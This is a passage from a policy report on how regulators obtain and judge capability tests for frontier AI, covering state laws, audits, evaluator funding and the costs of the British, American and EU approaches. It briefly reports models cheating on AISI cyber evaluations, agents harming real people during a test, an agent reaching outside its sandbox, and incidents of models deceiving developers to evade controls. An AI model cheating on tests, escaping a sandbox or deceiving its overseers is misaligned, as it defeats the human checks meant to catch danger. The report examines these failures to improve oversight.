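Quicker trials exist, but they test answering on a screen, which is a different skill from working at a bench. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a study in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. With help from models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, they were 4.16 times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from the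 two kinds of trial and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the quicker kind. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but its sample was small, with one large outlier, and can't establish that.

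Few governments ask for either kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, 90 of which list self-assessment as the method. Trials that measure what a model adds to a person's abilities appear only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations.

### When the claim holds

Borrowed tests don't always arrive too late, since at least one outside test stayed hard for AI models long enough for a slow regulator to use it. They will often arrive too late under certain conditions, which a regulator can check for each danger it covers.

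Borrowed tests arrive too late if they expire faster than the regulator can adopt them. Cyber comes closest to this, since the security company Armadin needed four weeks to beat the public benchmarks. If a test lasts four weeks, a one-month delay leaves no time to use it, so the regulator needs its own designers or a supplier who delivers directly to it. In biology, at least some tests have lasted long enough that borrowing them after a moderate delay is reasonable.

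Outsiders may also have no reason, or no means, to write the test. If too few customers want it, the government can pay outsiders to write it, and the regulator doesn't need its own designers. If the test needs secret material, such as unpublished software flaws, some government staff have to help design it, although a contractor with clearance could do much of the building.

The claim that borrowed tests arrive too late is most convincing for dangers that nobody has written a test for. Someone has to read an incident report or a transcript, recognise that existing tests would have missed the problem, and describe a task that would catch it. Outside designers may do this well, but they have no duty to do it for the regulator or to do it promptly. A regulator therefore needs a few people with enough design experience to specify a new test and judge whether the one they receive is any good.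 It also needs access to models early enough to use the test. This is a far smaller commitment than continually building six test suites.

Permanent staff are no guarantee either, because a government can let the team run down. According to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff and has had no permanent head since a director left after a few months in 2026. A regulator that relied only on such a team would be as exposed as if it relied on a single supplier.

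## Regulating without capability tests of the regulator's own

A regulator can avoid depending on any single test team by leaving the testing to developers and checking how well they manage the danger. American regulators have overseen meat and chemical plants this way since the 1990s.

Management-based regulation requires firms to study their own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Some versions also require firms to carry out the plan. A regulator can instead tell firms which equipment or methods to use, or it can limit the harm they cause and let them choose the method. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explained when the management-based approach should work.

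Which of these works best depends on what the regulator can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure the harm, a limit on it works well. If firms all use similar methods that change slowly, it can prescribe a good one. When neither is true, it may be best to make firms do the planning, because they know far more about their operations than the regulator does.

Frontier AI seems to fit that last description, because capability tests expire quickly and developers change their methods too often for anyone to prescribe one. If so, the tests' short life is a reason for a regulator not to base its work on them.

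Meat inspection is a working example. US inspectors used to check carcasses mainly by sight and smell, which doesn't reliably detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, set a limit at each point and keep records. Plants choose the limits, and inspectors review their plans and records.

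But the inspectors still test samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules however good its plan looks. An AI regulator without its own tests has no such check on a developer's plan until something goes wrong.

### Why a firm would follow its own plan

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs C. Only after planning does it learn M, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan. It expects a penalty of P₁ if it doesn't plan, and P₂ if it plans but doesn't follow through. The firm will therefore

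plan if E(M) − C > −P₁

carry out the plan if M > −P₂

where E(M) is the gain it expects before it has done any planning.

When M is positive, the regulator only has to make the firm plan, because the firm will then carry out the plan in its own interest. Massachusetts relies on this to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. Heavy users have to analyse where the chemicals go and write a plan for using less, but they don't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified.

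Some AI safeguards probably work the same way, since a developer whose model helps criminals will lose customers. Delaying a profitable release is different, because M is then negative and only the penalty can make the firm follow its plan. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The cap applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a fine for one violation of its own plan would cost such a company less than a day's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a developer broke its promises might hurt it more than the fine.

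Forcing firms to follow their plans also gives them a reason to plan less, or to hide options that would help the public but cost them money. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator usually has to enforce both the planning and the carrying out of the plan. Even then, a firm can comply by writing a vague plan, so someone has to check for vagueness.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government here as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to check whether they do so adequately. For frontier AI, adequate self-regulation includes choosing tests that still work.

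### Published safety frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

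The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and also requires developers to register and help pay the scheme's running costs, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly audits. California did so in September with SB 813, a voluntary scheme for approving evaluators.

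| Law | When its duties start | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published framework; serious incidents reported within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A framework, registration and fees; incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | A framework, a yearly independent audit and fees; incidents reported within 72 hours |
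| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027, with state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing compulsory for developers; evaluators may apply for state approval |

California can run SB 53 with little technical staff. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The act sets no penalty for relying on a poor test. A developer could write a framework around a saturated test, follow it and review it every year as the act requires, all without breaking the law.

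Disclosure still does some good. Outsiders know that Anthropic's tests had saturated because Anthropic said so in its system cards, and SB 53 now requires at least a summary of such assessments. A developer that materially changes its framework, as Anthropic did when it redefined its thresholds, has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The act has no procedure for rejecting a change, so the state would learn that a developer had moved a threshold but could not directly stop it.

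### Safety cases

A safety case requires more of a developer than a framework does, because the developer must give a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a stated use. SB 53 and the Illinois act require only summaries of risk assessments.

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as that releasing a model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It then breaks the claim into parts and supports each with evidence. The regulator only has to find a flaw in the argument, not prove that the model is dangerous. The developer then has to fix the flaw.

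The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability, or that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. The first argument needs a test that the model fails, so it no longer works once the test saturates. The second relies on other evidence, such as how long skilled people take to get past the model's classifiers. That evidence can still be useful after the capability test saturates, although it doesn't settle how strong the safeguards need to be.

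Anthropic's published reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was much like a safety case, even if nobody required one. METR could see from Anthropic's own account that the conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a staff survey. Noticing this took careful reading and an understanding of tests, but not a new test. Careful readers can find weaknesses in an argument this way, but someone still has to produce the better evidence needed to fix them.

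### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside checks of developers' compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary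 and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives a redacted copy, so its officials may see less of the evidence than the auditor did.

A competent auditor could find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, on the right model and before release, and whether it reported the results honestly. This is worth knowing because companies under commercial pressure cut corners.

But the audit measures compliance with the act. If a framework relies on a saturated cyber test, a developer complies by running that test. The act provides for recommendations on how the developer could better ensure compliance, but these would not naturally include replacing the test. The clause on the auditor's access covers "materials" and doesn't mention the model itself. An auditor might interpret both provisions broadly, but a cautious one could approve a programme of useless tests if it was well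 run.

To go further, the auditor would have to judge whether the tests are sound. According to Business Standard, a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 lists some of the faults to look for. Questions may be too predictable, models may be able to find answers in the test environment, and the marking may reward answers that only look right. Spotting these faults requires experience with test design.

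Auditors also lack settled rules. Cooley notes that AI audits differ from financial or privacy audits because they involve complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Until such standards exist, Illinois auditors will largely have to decide for themselves how thorough their audits should be.

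### Approved and registered evaluators

California started by setting up ways to recognise AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

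*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Because evaluators choose their own tests, California doesn't have to write any, and a developer would find it harder to game several organisations' different tests than one official test.

Agency staff will still have to assess the proposals. If one applicant offers a public benchmark that every strong model passes and another offers a hard private one, an official who can't tell them apart may approve both. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could supply the missing expertise, but some of their members would work for the companies under assessment.

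The tests may also expire after the agency has approved them. A designated organisation reports on its standards and methods once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. Cyber tests can expire within weeks, so one could be useless for most of a year before the first report is due. A good evaluator would replace it sooner. But the act doesn't expressly list using outdated tests as grounds for suspending an evaluator, although "failures to adhere to appropriate standards" might cover it.

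### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators depend on developers for money and access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

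The new laws deal with the most direct form of this conflict. In Illinois, a developer and its auditor can't hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. SB 813 also bars fees that depend on the result and requires developers to pay market rates. Under both, auditors may still want to please the developer so that they are hired again.

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool that would fund the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Developers would no longer control evaluators' fees, but they could still decide which evaluators get access to their models. In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control over what they publish. If several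 groups test the same model, a group that keeps quiet about a problem risks having another group report it.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes using existing government-contracted research centres as evaluators. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure facilities. The government would again pay for testing, although the testers would not be on the regulator's staff.

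Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. Better funding won't solve this problem with compulsory audits. Bauer-Kahan argues nearly the opposite, that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right, because a law can force a reluctant company to let auditors in but can't make its staff volunteer their concerns. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to publish their work so others can judge it, which would at least expose lazy audits.

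### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can learn things that a yearly audit would miss. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), by the news agency ANI. Newsom's experts are also considering whether California should require embedded evaluators at companies that develop the most powerful systems.

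An embedded evaluator can watch staff use an unreleased model, read transcripts of its failures and ask why the company dropped a test. None of this requires a benchmark on which models still have room to improve. METR's stay at Anthropic, for example, covered models that had not yet undergone outside testing.

Even so, METR's findings there relied partly on the trend in benchmark scores. A regulator would also need to see the full report, not the redacted public version. The September promises are voluntary too, and a company that dislikes what the visiting evaluators find could end the arrangement.

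### Duties triggered by size

The state laws decide which developers to regulate without testing what their models can do. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and keeps its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's law uses the same thresholds. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. By contrast, under a June 2026 presidential order, the National Security Agency uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models the order's voluntary federal scheme covers.

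A regulator can enforce a computing threshold using records, without knowing what a model can do. But the threshold also goes out of date. Only a handful of models exceed it today, and analysts expect about 30 to by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A threshold meant for the frontier would then cover many models well behind it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

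Training computation is only a stand-in for danger, because a model trained with less of it might be just as capable if its developer found a better training method. Checking whether the threshold still catches the dangerous models requires measuring what models on both sides of it can do. The state can rely on tests designed by others for this, provided they are good.

### Incidents, security and staff who speak up

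Incident reporting largely avoids the problem of expiring tests, because a reporting duty doesn't saturate and can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and Illinois gives them 72 hours after they have reason to believe one occurred. Both require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

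The weakness of incident reporting is that it depends on how lawmakers define an incident. Both states count injuries or deaths that result from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm on a catastrophic scale. They also count a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had no reported casualties, so it might not qualify. Widening the definition would be easier than building a test suite, but too wide a definition would swamp a small office with trivial reports.

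The incident reports could also help test designers, but they are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, outsiders will get only an anonymised yearly summary unless officials choose to send them more.

Regulators can also enforce security duties largely without capability tests of their own. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, whatever its test scores. Inspectors can use existing security audit methods to check who has access to the weights and whether an attempt to copy them would raise an alarm. They would need to know roughly how dangerous the model is only when deciding whether it needs protection from ordinary criminals or from a foreign state. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer, which must describe its security practices but doesn't have to meet a fixed standard.

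The staff who run a developer's tests will probably be the first to know that a test has expired. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or is violating the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone who knows only that a test has become too easy may not be covered, since relying on a weak test is neither a violation nor, by itself, a specific danger. A duty to disclose tests that have become too easy would fix this with little added burden.

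### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits could make a developer keep its tests current without any regulator. A company has a reason to find a better test if it knows that a court may later ask why it trusted one that every model passed. Under SB 813, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. This gives developers some reward for an audit without immunity.

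Test design would still matter in a lawsuit, where experts would argue over whether a test was good enough at the time. Unlike a regulator before a release, they would know what happened. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Illinois also chose not to let private citizens sue under SB 315, leaving enforcement to its attorney general.

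An insurer can add pressure before any harm occurs by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. The US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' engineers as outside auditors of chemical plants. Insurers can price the risk of a chemical accident because there have been many. An insurer would have no record of losses for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, so it would need capability tests as much as a regulator would.

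### The case for leaving test design to others

Cost is a strong argument for this approach. A regulator that doesn't have to keep developing several test suites can spend the money on inspectors, and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering its scheme. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves, because they see those rules as reasonable.

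Another argument for this approach is that developers can update tests faster than governments can. A developer can start changing its tests within a day of seeing a new ability. A government that had written a particular test into its rules would have to amend them, and developers would meanwhile train against a known test. Even updating California's definition of a frontier model involves a yearly review, a report to the legislature and, presumably, a new bill.

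A regulator that writes its own tests can also be captured, though people more often worry that one without tests will believe whatever companies tell it. A government tester depends on companies' goodwill for access, and once it has written a test, it has a reason to defend it. Liu objects that the federal cyber scheme lets the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. A regulator with no test of its own is freer to criticise everyone else's. It also avoids the impression that passing a government test means having the government's approval. California shares this concern, and SB 813 requires the state to publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

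Companies can still influence the rules when the regulator does no testing. Lawmakers amended the Illinois audit clause partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, Rewind 93.5 reported. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. A company that will undergo the audits helped decide what they cover, though the changes may all be improvements.

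Developers can renew their tests faster than any government can, but speed alone doesn't keep tests current. Many of Anthropic's tests still saturated, and being able to replace a test quickly doesn't give a company enough reason to do so when that test lets it release its model.

The cost argument is the strongest, and for many dangers it is probably decisive. Society can learn from a fraud or a small data breach, so incident reports, security inspections and lawsuits may be enough. For a harm that could kill many people the first time, the regulator needs to know beforehand whether the developer's evidence means anything. It could learn most of this by requiring each framework to name the test behind every threshold, the best score so far and the point at which the developer will replace the test. An auditor could check those entries and rerun a sample of the tests. The regulator would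 then need a few people who can tell when a stated replacement point is too late, and the power to refuse a framework for that reason, neither of which SB 53 currently provides for.

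## Writing, commissioning or borrowing tests: the choices governments have made

Staff who can judge a developer's tests can also help a government get better ones, by writing new tests, specifying them for outsiders to write, or choosing among existing ones. Britain writes the most tests itself, the European Union mostly commissions them, and the United States has divided the work between a small civilian centre and the National Security Agency (NSA). All three also borrow existing tests.

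### Britain writes tests and also buys them

AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, or roughly $80 million, based on the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over five years, that would be £24 million a year, well over twice the American centre's budget.

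Besides its cyber ranges, AISI has written RepliBench, which measures the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other machines, and SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Limiting access to approved users is one way to keep such tools from dangerous people, but it achieves less if an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it. Officials deciding whether to restrict access need to know whether agents can do this, and a company selling tests would have few other customers for the answer.

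AISI gives away much of the software around its tests. It released Inspect, its system for running evaluations, in April 2024, and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. A more recent tool, optstop, stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power. Releasing this software does little to compromise AISI's held-out tasks, and other governments can use it instead of building their own.

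AISI writes its own tests but has still had problems running them. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also had to strengthen the security of its test environments after agents acted against real people and organisations during one test, and on 1 October it said some of this work remained. A government that borrowed the same tests would need much the same security, and staff who could spot the cheating.

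AISI also pays outsiders. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent harnesses. In July 2025 it contracted a partner to work on evaluations of cyber and autonomous abilities, after receiving 18 bids, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. Plenty of suppliers seem willing, though some of the bidders may not have been able to write a test that strong models fail. AISI has commissioned an outside review of its risk assessment methods, for which Find a Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records offers of about £64,000.

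### America's civilian centre and its classified test

The American centre, CAISI, lost one director within days in April 2026. The replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

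Critics fear that political pressure could now change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both may be right, but outsiders can't easily check for political interference while the centre publishes nothing. Hiring in-house test designers protects a government from pressure by suppliers, but its own politicians can still interfere.

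With so little money, CAISI has relied on other organisations to write tests. DualChem, its chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, uses dual-use questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, a gap in earlier tests, which mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts put the questions together, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government also contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together.

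Fenkell also argued that governments need tests of their own because models overfit to widely distributed ones, meaning they do well on those tests without being equally good at the underlying skill. His company sells tests, but the point is sound. However, keeping a test secret helps prevent overfitting whoever owns the test. In DualChem's case, the government depends on Scale to keep the questions secret.

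The United States has a test of cyber abilities that only the government holds. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, told federal agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process by 1 August. Models that reach a secret threshold count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks their developers for up to 30 days' access before the models go to "trusted partners", mostly companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The scheme is voluntary. Thirty days is long compared with the few days that some outside testers get.

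The NSA can draw on unpublished software flaws and its knowledge of foreign attackers, and it can keep the tasks away from anyone who trains models. But it had at most two months to build the process, while AISI needed five months for the Zero Energy range alone, so the first version may have reused existing material. The public tests available in July would have been a poor basis for it. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios, as reported by The Next Web, that those tests covered "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities".

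Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the government to learn when the NSA's test has expired. If every new model passes, developers may notice that they keep getting requests for access, but the public will not know why. The order covers only cyber abilities, so America's testing for biological and chemical dangers still depends heavily on CAISI and its partners.

The latest American steps rely on the companies. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have since promised to set up internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked Associated Press what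 role government testing would play if companies also evaluate themselves and hire their own evaluators. The accord does not appear to have settled that role.

### The EU's power to test and its contracts

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model directly or appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. It needs tests to use these powers, and in 2025 its AI Office invited bids to supply them. The Commission's official notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers the software and cloud computing for testing agents.

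The contractors must hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen and set thresholds, then build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. They must also fit existing public tests into the same framework, run more complex studies on demand, and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

This list is sensible because an official who knows which threshold a test relates to can tell what it means when models saturate it. However, the same contractors may describe the danger, help set the threshold, and build and run the test. Mingyan Liu objected to the NSA's combined role as standard-setter and judge, and a similar worry applies here. AI Office staff, who take part in the workshops, can overrule the contractors only if they know enough to disagree.

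The contracts are also small. The six lots are worth €9.08 million in total, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, an online post, puts the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks at €1.8 million. The winning group has three years for the work, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). That comes to €600,000 a year, or an average of €100,000 for each of the three partners and three subcontractors, which would hardly pay for one experienced specialist.

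Buying tests has also been slow. Bids for the EU AI Office's tender closed on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and FAR.AI announced its selection more than five months later. IT Pro reported on the Capgemini consortium for cyber risks only in November 2026. If the consortium won the cyber lot of the same tender, as its subject suggests, more than 14 months passed between the closing date and the public announcement, about as long as FrontierMath's hardest level took to saturate. The Commission should be able to order later tests faster, since its contracts already provide for work on demand.

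The law also can't guarantee that the Commission gets a model in time. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The delay had nothing to do with who wrote the tests, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. The official also admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on American technology.

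The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work and has so far mostly gathered information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first requests to developers to 24 August, not 29 August. By October the EU had sent over 30 requests. Mondaq's account suggests most were about copyright and summaries of training data, so the total is a poor guide to how much the Office has done about dangerous abilities.

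### What governments borrow

Governments can borrow tests from each other. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. AISI also agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Borrowing lets a government use unpublished tests without asking a developer for them. But it depends on the partner remaining capable, and CAISI's recent troubles show that a partner can lose its capability quickly.

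Developers who write tests have unmatched access to their models but also a commercial interest in the results. Companies sometimes write tests together, which makes it harder for one of them to tailor a test to its own model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic planned a shared benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to score how much harm a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) could do. The benchmark would measure safeguards more than capability, but a regulator could use it to check developers' claims about their protections.

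A regulator also has to judge the outside evaluators whose results it reads. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management and money. It discussed the system with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating such models. Some of the organisations the Office consulted may therefore later be scored themselves. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but the Office should publish how it weighed their advice.

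### The three ways compared

| | Writing | Commissioning | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Five months for Zero Energy | About 20 months for DualChem, less under an existing contract | A day for a public test, perhaps months for a private one |
| Secrecy | Only staff and close partners see the tasks | The supplier and its subcontractors see them too | Weak if the test is public |
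| Cost | Highest, since staff need paying between tests | €600,000 a year in the EU's CBRN contract | Mostly computing and staff time |
| Independence | Exposed to politicians, and to developers if access is voluntary | Exposed to suppliers that also work for developers | Exposed to whoever wrote or funded the test |
| Fit to national threats | Good | Good if officials can write a clear specification | A matter of luck |
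| Classified knowledge | Available to cleared staff | Available to cleared contractors | Rarely available |

The times in the first row measure different things, since AISI's five months exclude the years spent building the team and DualChem's 20 months include setting up the partnership. A government starting from nothing would probably get its first test faster by commissioning it, but one with an experienced team could write its next test faster than it could buy one.

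Writing tests in-house isn't always the best way to keep them secret, either. An in-house team shares its tasks with fewer outsiders, but it still has to protect them from the models being tested. AISI learned this when an agent in a sandbox reconstructed part of AISI's research activity. A specialist supplier might build more secure environments because it runs them for several customers, but one mistake can then affect all of them, as Irregular's did.

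Independence is harder to compare because every tester depends on someone. A government can reduce the risk of undue influence by using testers that depend on people with different interests. A politician who wants good news about American AI can press CAISI, but has less influence over AISI. A developer can influence an evaluator it pays, but has less influence over a contractor paid by the Commission.

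Governments that look independent of each other may still use the same supplier. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the EU, having already won a contract for such work from the American centre. Both benefit from its experience without having to pay to build it from scratch. But if SecureBio overlooked a route to a biological weapon, both might miss it. A leak could also weaken both sets of tests if they share any tasks.

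Only some tests have to be written by people with access to classified information. A cyber test may need unpublished software flaws, and a biological test may need details too sensitive to give a commercial supplier. The Commission has no intelligence agency, so it would need a member state to share such material. For most tests of what a model knows or can do on a computer, staff with security clearance have no great advantage over good experts without it.

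### What a small team would cost

A government that wanted a small permanent team to cover cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy might hire two specialists for each field, four engineers to run the harness and sealed environments, two people to analyse scores and read transcripts, and a head. These 15 people would cost $3.75 million a year, assuming $250,000 each including overheads. AISI's early hiring suggests that a government could find this many within a year if it paid enough.

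Computing costs depend on how many long agent tasks the team runs. Taking $400 a run, close to GPT-6 Astra's cost on Zero Energy, with 50 tasks and METR's six attempts at each:

50 × 6 × $400 = $120,000 for each model

Testing 12 models a year would cost about $1.4 million. This is probably more than the final scoring would need, because most tasks are much shorter than Zero Energy, but it leaves some money for the trial runs.

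The EU's tender can be used to estimate the price of outside contracts. Its lots for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks are worth €5.6 million in total, or about €1.9 million a year if all three run for three years, like the CBRN lot. Doubling this to allow for replacing tests more than once in that time gives about $4.3 million a year, at $1.15 to the euro.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
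|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 people at $250,000 | $3.75 million |
| Computing | 12 models, 300 runs each, at $400 | $1.4 million |
| Contracts | Twice the yearly value of three EU lots | $4.3 million |
| Total | | About $9.5 million |

The salaries are the weakest assumption. If the team had to pay $500,000 a person to compete with AI companies, the total would be about $13 million. The estimate leaves out laboratory trials with human volunteers, secure buildings for classified work and the purchase of unpublished software flaws.

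Even the lower figure would take nearly all of CAISI's $10 million, which also has to pay for its work on standards. AISI could cover it with about an eighth of its budget. For a country with a large economy, $10 million to $15 million a year is a small sum, so the harder problems are probably hiring good people and keeping them after a change of government.

Developers might provide some of the computing for free. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. The lab will work on detecting biological threats, so accepting the credits is less awkward than it would be for a body that judges the companies' models. A test team should pay for its own computing, since $1.4 million is a small price for avoiding the suspicion that free computing would cause.

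### Which mixture suits which danger

AISI is the best-funded of these bodies, yet it still buys and borrows tests and pays outsiders to criticise its methods. Smaller governments have even more reason to combine these approaches, but the right combination depends on the danger being tested for.

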